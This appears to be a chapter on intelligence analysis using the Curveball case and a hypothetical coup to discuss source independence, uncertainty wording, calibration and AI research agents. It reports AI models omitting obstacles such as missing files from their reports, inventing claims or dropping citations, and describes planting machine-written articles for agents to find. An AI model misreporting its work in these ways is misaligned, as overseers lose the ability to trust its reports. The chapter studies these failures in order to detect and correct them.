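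Meanwhile, the agencies' wording became more certain. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they couldn't confirm it. By September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the mobile units. Curveball had told the Germans that he had assembled equipment on only one truck and had heard about other sites second-hand, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Germans say U.S. used bad Iraq data*.

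The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons attributed its claims about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". One source, Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports, and three others had supplied one each. One of the three was linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, and analysts started using the report again two months later. Another took back his story in 2003. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible", which few readers outside the agencies would have guessed apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible.

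Around the time the estimate went to press, a representative of the German service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that his service would deny this if anyone asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed there were plenty of other sources.

On December 19 an officer argued at a CIA meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. Nobody had vetted him, and he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in his new country. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The officer objected that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The analyst prevailed. The official who had called the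 meeting wrote a summary that played down the doubts, and apparently the summary went no further. The official recognised at the time that without Curveball the case would have one other human source, "but not much more".

The objections grew milder as officials wrote them down and passed them to their superiors. They never reached Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, who presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. The division chief later recalled warning both Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, shortly before the speech. Both men denied it. McLaughlin (2005) argued that someone should have turned the lunchtime warning into a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports. That would probably have helped, though Defense HUMINT did write a formal notice about the exile group's man, and Powell's speech still included his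 claim.

After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. He also claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident there in 1998, but he wasn't in Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reporting that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that two CIA analysts who had questioned his reliability lost their positions for "causing waves".

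### The arithmetic of false corroboration

A short calculation shows how much it matters whether reports are independent. Suppose the analyst in the coup case starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the colonel has cancelled leave. The analyst then receives three reports that he has, one from the clerk, one in a local newspaper and one from a friendly embassy. Each report is three times as likely to appear if he has cancelled leave as if he hasn't.

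The calculation is easiest in odds. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and each independent report multiplies the first number by 3. The clerk's report makes the odds 3 to 4, which is a chance of 3 in 7, or about 43%. The newspaper's report then raises the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%, and the embassy's raises them to 27 to 4, or about 87%.

Suppose the newspaper printed what the clerk told a cousin, and the embassy cabled home what it read in the newspaper. Both would have repeated the clerk's story whether or not it was true, so their reports add no evidence. The odds stay at 3 to 4 and the chance at 43%. An analyst who counts the three reports as independent will tell the minister 87%, and one who counts ten copies this way will be more than 99.99% sure. A minister might sensibly bring the families home at 87% but wait at 43%.

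Many cases fall somewhere between copied and independent reports. If the newspaper's reporter rang the barracks before printing the story, that call adds some evidence. If it multiplies the odds by 1.5, the chance rises from 43% to about 53%. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and treat three independent reports as copies, telling the minister 43% when the right answer is 87%.

The calculation also assumes that the factor of 3 is correct. A clerk who would tell the same story whether or not it was true has a factor of 1, and his report leaves the chance at 20% however often he repeats it. Curveball's 100 reports had much the same weakness. The second foreign service that officially backed him was also receiving his reports, so its support partly repeated his own claims.

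### What AI citations are worth

An AI research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with links. Whoever checks the links has to determine whether each page exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it is independent of the other pages. Software can now do the first check rather well.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected more than 220,000 links from AI answers. They tried to open each link and searched for the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Across the ten systems they compared on research tasks, 5–18% of links failed to open, and 3–13% also had no archived copy. The pages in this second group probably never existed, although the archive does miss some real pages. Google's research agent had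 the highest share of these links, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model also ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions, extracted each claim with its link, and used another model to judge whether the page supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. As the limit on tool uses, such as searches, rose from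 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Those figures may be somewhat too harsh. The software applied a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it, including some the link may not have been meant to cover. The judging model also counted uncertain cases as failures, and people reviewed only 50–100 of its verdicts. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better. Even so, many more of the linked pages were on the right topic than supported the claim, and a reader who only skims a page will usually miss the difference.

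Many of the errors arise inside the system, when one agent hands its notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each agent in three open-source research systems wrote with what it had received. It counted as errors both invented claims and claims that had lost some or all of their citations. Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in 0.9–14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote research notes made them in 70.8%. The agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it, and about 31% of those were invented claims.

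The automatic checker in that experiment agreed exactly with human graders on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the percentages are approximate. Citation accuracy improved by several points when Hirsch and colleagues told the final agent not to use uncited material and gave it passages from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. ICD 206 similarly requires people to cite the most original source.

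The hardest of the three questions for software is whether sources are independent. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of how research agents handle provenance, gives an example in which an agent reports that Veramoor, an invented place, dates from 1204 and that many sources agree. All of those sources trace back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. In a more deceptive version, the pages form two chains that look separate and meet only at the forum post. An agent that reads one page back along each chain will find two different sources and may well stop checking.

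Asking a model whether two documents share an origin is not enough either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on medical papers, several of which can come from the same clinical trial. The models gave such papers too much combined weight, even when they could recognise the connection when asked about it separately. This is the same mistake as counting 600 patients despite knowing that two articles describe the same 300.

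*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a workable rule for tracing the "evidence root, not the outlet". An evidence root is an act that produced new evidence, such as an interview, a measurement or an experiment. Two newspapers that interviewed different soldiers have two roots, while twenty websites that summarise one interview share a single root. An article that begins "multiple outlets report" adds no root. How well the rule works depends on how much is known about the roots, and websites often don't mention where they got a story.

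### Planted and machine-written material

The sources may also be deliberately false, and someone may have written them for the agent to find. Suppose a rival of the colonel wants the embassy to panic. He has a language model write twenty articles about the cancelled leave, each in different words, and posts them on twenty local news sites. An AI agent finds them all. The links work and every page supports the sentence in the agent's report, so the report passes the first two checks even though nobody saw anything at the barracks.

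*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that standard measures of similarity to an original article give independent reports of the same event almost as high a score as rewrites. Discarding every article similar enough to be a rewrite would therefore discard real confirmation too. The paper instead compares the names and quotations in two articles to see whether the later one adds any information. That should work on ordinary news agency copy, but it may work less well against the colonel's rival, who can invent a new eyewitness for each site.

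Detecting machine-written text is of limited help in checking a claim. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that put a hidden mark in the text as the model writes it from methods that try to infer the author afterwards. A forger can avoid the mark by choosing a model that doesn't leave one, and inference gives only a probability. Even knowing that AI wrote a story doesn't show whether the story is true, since an honest newspaper may use AI to translate its reporting, and people planted false stories long before they had AI.

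There is little evidence on how AI systems for intelligence work cope with any of this. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of AI that works mostly with public information. More than twenty listed invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system produced it. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that nobody else could reproduce. Every study of AI agents in the review tested them under benign conditions, with nobody trying to deceive them.

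### Gaps that the system doesn't mention

A report with sound sources can also mislead if the writer leaves out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

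In the coup case, the missing file could be last night's satellite photographs. The AI system can't open them, so it writes the page from the clerk's cable and the press, and adds that it found no sign of troops leaving the barracks. That statement is true, but the minister will assume that the system checked the photographs. An analyst who did this would break ICD 203's rules on information gaps, and checking the endnotes wouldn't reveal the omission, because endnotes list only the sources the analyst used.

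This kind of omission is easier to catch in software than in a person. An analyst may forget about an unread file or be embarrassed to mention it, but a system can be built to log every file it tries to open. A simple program can then compare the log with the report and list any failures the report leaves out. This program should be separate from the model that wrote the report, since that model has already omitted the failure once.

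### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer who gets only the finished page and a list of links will mostly check that the links work, which a machine does better. Showing the reviewer the exact passage behind each main judgment, with enough context to make sense of it, would be more useful. The clerk's "I think the leave was cancelled" should appear word for word. Next to the passage, the reviewer needs to see how the source could know, who has tested the source, and any doubts people have raised. CIA officers had many doubts about Curveball, but the people who needed to know about them were reading documents that didn't mention them.

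The reviewer should also see the number of original sources instead of the number of documents, with a warning wherever a claim's origin can't be traced. "Fourteen articles, one known origin, three of unknown origin" is less impressive than fourteen citations, but more useful to the minister. The system could then remove the most important source and redo the assessment. The official who wrote up the December 2002 meeting did this in his head and found that almost nothing remained. If he had put the result in his summary, the doubts would have been harder to play down.

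Machines can do much of this with little help. They can open links, save copies, confirm that a quotation appears on the page and list the searches that failed. They can also attach a withdrawal notice to a report and find every later document that used it. US agencies couldn't do that reliably when Curveball's story was discredited, because they had no electronic record of which papers relied on which sources. ODNI has since issued a technical specification for recording citations as data, partly to make them easier to trace.

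Models and people should both check whether a page supports a sentence. A model can sort thousands of claims and send the doubtful ones to a person, but the person should also read a random sample of the claims it passed, since some of those will be wrong too. Software can trace a claim from source to source as far as the sources cite each other, but it can't detect that the newspaper's anonymous official and the embassy's trusted contact are the same person, the clerk's cousin. Someone has to ring the newspaper and the embassy to ask who their sources are. If they won't answer, the analyst should count them as one source and tell the minister why.

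## Stating uncertainty so that it survives until the decision

Once the analyst in the coup case has decided how far to trust the clerk, the minister still needs to know how sure the analyst is. On the page, the analyst expresses this in one word, "likely". If the analyst means 60% and the minister takes it to mean 85%, much of the careful work on sources is wasted.

### A serious possibility

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the board had in mind. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked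 the rest of the board. They had all approved the sentence, but one member had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the others something in between.

No attack came, but that doesn't show whose odds were most accurate, since someone who says 80% should expect to be wrong one time in five. A follow-up estimate the same year repeated the phrase.

Military planners used a similar phrase when advising President Kennedy before the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. They thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of working, but their paper gave it "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the paper, later explained that he had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy read it as encouragement.

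After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and a colleague on the board, Max Foster, tried to tie the words to numbers. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, then realised that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt they started from the numbers and defined five grades: "almost certain" (about 93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

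Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and to use it without "serious", "distinct" or any other adjective that hints at odds. For example, a photograph can show exactly where an airfield is, and if military aircraft are parked there, it is almost certainly a military airfield. But whether the other country will lengthen the runway may be unknowable, because its leaders may not have decided. The colonel in the coup case may not have decided either, and if so, collecting more intelligence will not reveal his decision.

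Some colleagues thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision. Kent disparagingly called them "poets", but he conceded their best argument, that many readers are poets too and won't notice a carefully chosen word. A few offices hung the chart on the wall. Some people wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate, but Kent thought that impractical.

### The American and British scales

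Both countries now have official scales. In ICD 203, ODNI lets analysts choose between two sets of terms, separated here by a slash, and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. The British "probability yardstick" comes from the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | Range | UK terms | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
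| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

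The scales look alike but differ in ways that could matter. An American analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 42% has to write "unlikely", while a British one has to write "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying and is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. The American ranges share endpoints, so 80% could be either "likely" or "very likely". The British ranges have gaps, one of which contains 50%, so a British analyst who thinks the chances are even has no term for it.

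An AI system that reads reports from both countries should therefore convert each uncertainty word into its probability range and record which scale it came from, rather than copy the word from one report into another. Kent found the same problem within one government, where photo-interpreters wrote "possible" for what he would have called "probable".

### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose two analysts each put the chance of a coup at 60%. Anna relies on the clerk alone, while Ben has the clerk, an intercepted call and satellite photographs, which all agree. If the defence attaché then reports that colonels in that country always cancel leave before exercises, Anna's figure may drop to 20% and Ben's may hardly move. They started with the same likelihood, but Ben had more analytic confidence, meaning that better evidence and reasoning supported his figure.

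The minister can use this difference to judge whether it is worth waiting. If one phone call could change the figure a lot, and the families are safe for another day, the minister should probably make the call first.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that a coup is unlikely" may remember only "high", or may think that "high confidence" makes the coup even less likely. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. It then adds a short statement of where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

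The distinction between likelihood and confidence has caused a lot of trouble in practice. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, found that agencies defined confidence differently, that many reports seemed to default to "moderate", and that senior readers were confused. The paper considered four options, including doing nothing and replacing confidence levels. It also pointed out that likelihood and confidence aren't fully independent. An analyst can judge with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

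A simple program could catch that combination in an AI-written report. But the British statement of reasons seems more useful than the rating. A minister who reads "this depends on one clerk, and the attaché could check it today" can ask for that check, but wouldn't know to do so from "moderate confidence" alone.

### What readers take the words to mean

An official scale only helps readers who know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the words on the American scale on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. One group saw only the words. The other groups could also click a link to the official table, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the word.

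| How readers saw the scale | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Wintle and colleagues calculated overlap by dividing the width the two ranges shared by the total width they covered together. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, shares 10 points out of 19 and scores 53%. This measure is rather strict, since a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% scores only 40% despite being entirely within the official range. Brackets are also well ahead on a more lenient measure, the share of best estimates that fall inside the official range.

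Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did checked it for about two statements in eight. A glossary at the back of every report, which some of Kent's supporters had wanted, would probably do no better.

People also tended to read the milder words as stronger than the official scale defines them. On average, readers' best estimate for "likely" was about 73%, near the top of its 55–80% range. An analyst who thinks a coup has a 57% chance and correctly writes "likely" may therefore leave the minister thinking the chance is closer to three in four. Even writing "likely (55–80%)" doesn't fully solve this, because the reader still can't tell that the analyst had 57% in mind.

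The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more precise than it is. That's a fair worry, but "about 55%, mostly on one source" addresses it better than a word that readers interpret differently. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit whose analysts at first resisted numbers because they thought numbers would look scientific, but later got used to them.

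### How accurate the analysts' numbers were

That Canadian unit's numbers could be checked against events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. From 2005 to 2011, the analysts wrote a chance out of ten beside each forecast in the internal version of a report. Experts from outside the unit then determined what had happened. In 94% of 1,514 forecasts, the outcome was the one the analysts had rated more likely.

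Checking only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50% is a weak test, since 55% and 95% count the same. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074, while someone who forecast every event at the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240.

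A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The Canadians were about 13 percentage points off on average, mostly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes cut the gap to under 5 points by moving each forecast further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%. They advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this adjustment. The adjustment also turned 90% into 100%, and nobody should treat a 90% forecast as certain just before an irreversible action.

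Analysts were more cautious when forecasts were harder or mattered more to policymakers. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that training may make this worse, because analysts hear a lot about overconfidence and almost nothing about underconfidence. If an analyst says 60% when 80% would be right, a minister may leave the families in danger.

These results have limitations. The forecasts came from one division, and Barnes had worked in the unit. About 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the numbered ones were too vague to settle clearly. Including either group changes the score only slightly. When Mandel and Barnes treated the forecasts without numbers as 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097. When they instead added the unclear cases, scoring the outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or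 0.75 rather than 0 or 1, the score was 0.090. Some questions may also have been easy, since it usually isn't hard to predict that two countries won't go to war within six months. But *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of it.

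The readers never saw these numbers, because the finished reports left them out.

### How the doubt disappeared from the Iraq estimate

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq did not convey some analysts' doubts to the people deciding on war. A US Senate committee investigated and found a problem it called "layering". Analysts built new assessments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. The committee found this in "a few significant instances", according to the copy of its conclusions on OnTheIssues, a website about politicians' positions.

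In the coup case, layering could happen over three reports. On Monday an analyst writes that the colonel has probably cancelled leave. On Wednesday a colleague cites that report and writes that, because leave has been cancelled, the colonel is probably preparing his troops to move. On Friday a third analyst writes that, because troops are preparing to move, a coup is probable. If each judgement has a 75% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, but the minister reads only Friday's report and sees a single "probable".

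Kent had noticed a small version of this in single sentences. On his scale "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75%, so "we believe it likely" would strictly mean about 56%. He thought writers rarely meant the lower figure and were only trying to sound modest. He would have taken the odds from "likely" and ignored "we believe".

The estimate also gave confidence levels without explaining them, according to the 2019 paper that ODNI released. Readers could see that the agencies claimed to be confident, but not what evidence they were relying on. Much of the case about biological weapons depended on a source known as Curveball.

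Then the agencies published an unclassified version, the White Paper. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) quotes a classified judgment that Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500. In the same sentence, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. According to an article archived by Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the United Nations, the White Paper omitted this admission. It also cut the first three words of "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production", which turned an estimate into a statement of fact.

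The White Paper also hid disagreement. It didn't name the dissenting agencies, although they were widely regarded as the main experts on the disputed points, according to a copy of the committee's findings on the blog Progress Pond. It left out a dissent about drones entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* adds that the White Paper contained some threatening language that wasn't in the classified estimate.

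Better caveats wouldn't have fixed the estimate. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reported that the committee found the estimate's main judgments overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. But someone who had read "we have little specific information" next to the tonnage might at least have asked where the tonnage came from.

Kent described a cruder remedy. His office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The analysts worried that someone would separate the tables from their warnings, so they printed a notice in red across the tables telling readers not to use them without the full cautionary text.

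An AI system can store each judgment as a record that contains the claim, its probability, the reasons for doubt and the earlier judgments it depends on. A program can then block the claim from being passed on without the rest of the record. If a judgment turns out to be wrong, the program can also mark the later judgments that depend on it for revision.

### Five links that must all hold

Layering is dangerous partly because people are bad at guessing how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose that the minister is considering an accusation against the colonel, and that it stands only if five things are true:

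1. The clerk really saw the order cancelling leave.
2. The translator understood him.
3. The order covered the whole garrison.
4. The colonel gave it because of a plot and not an exercise.
5. The plot is for this month.

Suppose also that each is 95% likely, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

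Suppose a conclusion depends on five independent steps, and the analyst is 95% sure of each. The chance that all five are right is about 77%. Each step would just qualify as "almost certain" on the American scale, but the whole chain is only "likely". To be 95% sure of all five, the analyst would need to be about 99% sure of each. With ten steps at 95%, the chance that all are right falls to about 60%.

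The words "given that the ones before it are true" matter because, if someone had rated each link at 95% separately, the probability that the whole chain holds could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It would be 95% if a single cause, such as a lying clerk, accounted for every failure, and 75% if no two links ever failed together. So a reviewer who sees five separate scores of 95% can't just multiply them, let alone report the average.

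The calculation can also make a conclusion look weaker than it is. There might still be a plot even if the translator made a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the accusation is true even if some link in this argument fails. The total is 77% plus 20% of the remaining 23%, or about 82%. Analysts should multiply the probabilities of the links when an argument depends on all of them, and account separately for other ways the conclusion could be true.

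An AI agent that searches, translates, summarises, infers and then acts goes through a chain like this in every task. If it passes only its latest sentence to the next step, it will layer its judgments as the analysts did.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 77% is enough depends on what someone plans to do with it. Let *p* be the probability that the judgment is right. If acting on a false judgment costs *H*, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If holding back when the judgment is true costs *L*, the expected cost of holding back is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when

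*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

Suppose the minister thinks that falsely accusing the colonel in public would do nine times as much harm as staying silent about a real plot. Then *H* is 9 and *L* is 1, and the bar is 9/10, or 90%. On the American scale "likely" stops at 80%, so it never reaches the bar. "Very likely" runs from 80% to 95%, so the minister can't tell from the phrase whether the probability reaches the bar. In this case the analyst has to give a number.

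The bar is different for other actions. If flying the families home for nothing is as bad as leaving them there during a coup, the bar is 50%. Quietly moving them to a hotel near the airport does little harm, and if failing to do so in a real coup would be nine times as bad as moving them for nothing, the bar is 10%. A 77% chance of a coup therefore justifies the hotel and the flight but not the accusation. The hotel would still make sense if the analyst thought a coup "unlikely". Kent worried about this case too, because a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, and calling it "improbable" makes it sound as though it doesn't.

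An AI system therefore needs a separate confidence cut-off for each kind of action. The minister should choose the costs, *H* and *L*, that determine these cut-offs. A system that chooses these costs itself is making a policy decision for the minister, even if all its probabilities are right.

The formula assumes that the only options are to act now or never, when often the best move is to spend an hour finding out more. It also assumes that the reported probability is accurate. Suppose a system reports 92%, but its judgments at that level are right only 80% of the time. The report would pass the threshold, but acting on the accusation would have an expected harm of 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, more than twice the 0.8 expected from holding back.

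### What AI systems do with doubt

There are several ways to get a probability from a language model, and none works everywhere. The simplest is to ask it, but *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier research that models tend to be overconfident. Another is to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers agree. This requires comparing meanings, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer.

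Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming. How well a method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Two methods that compare repeated answers did best overall. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as a very small model in the study did on a mathematics question, even while its internal state showed signs of uncertainty. A model repeating its answer is a bit like the clerk repeating his report, which doesn't make the report more likely to be true.

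Many of these methods are also built to rank doubtful answers below solid ones. This helps in choosing which ten claims a reviewer should read first. But a score of 0.9 from a ranking method needn't mean a 90% chance of being right, so nobody should use it in the formula above until they have checked the method's scores against outcomes.

Ou and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower estimates of their own uncertainty. The larger models may be more accurate. But if an agency sends a case to a person whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold, fewer cases will reach that person after the agency switches to a larger model, even if the number of mistakes hasn't fallen by as much. The agency therefore needs to reset the threshold for each new model.

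A language model learned the word "likely" from millions of people who don't agree on what it means, so without instructions there is no reason to expect the model to use it for 55–80%, as the official table does. Giving the model the table helps only if the model applies it every time. It is safer to have the model produce a number and have an ordinary program look up the word in the table. The program can then print both, and the agency can later check the numbers against what happened.

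*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a British report, urged the government's head of intelligence assessment to write guidance on communicating uncertainty, including standard terms. It also found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI findings when sources that didn't involve AI corroborated them. That's sensible as long as the other source is independent and not, for example, a newspaper article that the AI system had already used.

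Models also differ widely in how often they admit they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the percentage on which the model guessed instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

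These percentages are easy to misread because they don't measure how many false statements a user receives. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the other ten gives six wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the other sixty also gives six. The rate does help a reader interpret an answer given without a caveat. Such an answer carries some information about the model's certainty if the model usually declines when it doesn't know, but much less if it guesses more often than not.

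### Whether a good record justifies trust in one judgment

AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

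A minister could reasonably ask why anyone should still prefer the analyst. Most agencies have never scored their analysts, so the choice may be between a system with an excellent record and a person with none. In that situation, the system's record is a strong reason to start from its estimate.

But a record covers many questions, and the minister has only one. When a perfectly calibrated system reports 90%, it will still be wrong in one case out of ten, and its score can't show which case. A system can also be perfectly calibrated without ever warning anyone. If coups happen in that country in 2% of fortnights, it only has to report 2% every fortnight.

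A higher accuracy threshold also requires a longer track record. Suppose someone wants evidence that a system is right more than 90% of the time when it calls for a public accusation. A system that is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 29 cases in a row right, so it takes 29 comparable cases without a mistake to make luck an unlikely explanation. Showing that it is right more than 99% of the time takes about 299 such cases. No ministry has that many, so it has to rely on evidence from other kinds of question and hope that the skill carries over.

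The coup case gives several reasons to doubt that it will. Contest questions need an outcome that everyone can agree on later, but the colonel's plans may never become known if he drops them. The colonel may also have arranged the evidence to fool the forecaster, which nobody has done in most contest questions. A contest forecast rarely changes what it predicts, whereas a public accusation could frighten the colonel into moving early. The Metaculus tie was between teams, so it doesn't show that any single bot would match the professionals.

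A single outcome won't show whether an estimate was sound. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observed that an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be completely right. If an AI system gives a 92% chance of a plot and there turns out to be none, the system may be unreliable, or this may be one of the roughly one in twelve such cases that a reliable system would get wrong.

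A good record can justify more trust when an action requires only a low probability and is easy to undo. If the system's forecast is above 10%, the ministry can book the hotel, and a mistake costs a few nights' rooms. Before the accusation, someone needs to look beyond the system's average and find out what this particular 92% rests on, how many links the reasoning has, and whether the colonel could have supplied any of them.

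## Testing an assessment against rival explanations

Even if the clerk in the coup case is telling the truth and the analyst has stated the odds carefully, the colonel may only be preparing for the usual seasonal exercise. Good sources don't help much if the analyst stops looking for other explanations once one fits.

Agencies teach structured analytic techniques mainly to deal with this problem. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 handbook of these techniques, opens with what it calls the "mind-set" challenge: foreign events are complicated, information about them is incomplete and ambiguous, and the human mind has limits.

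### Ways of arguing with a judgment

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what a judgment takes for granted. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what would make it false, and how the judgment would change if it were. In the coup case, the first assumption would be that the colonel wouldn't cancel leave just for an exercise.

A devil's advocate makes the strongest possible case against a view that everyone else holds, whether or not the advocate believes the argument. A red team is a group that thinks as the opponent would. If three officers play the colonel and plan a coup, they may well decide to hold it during the exercise season, because nobody will wonder about the fuel. The season is then a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of a coup.

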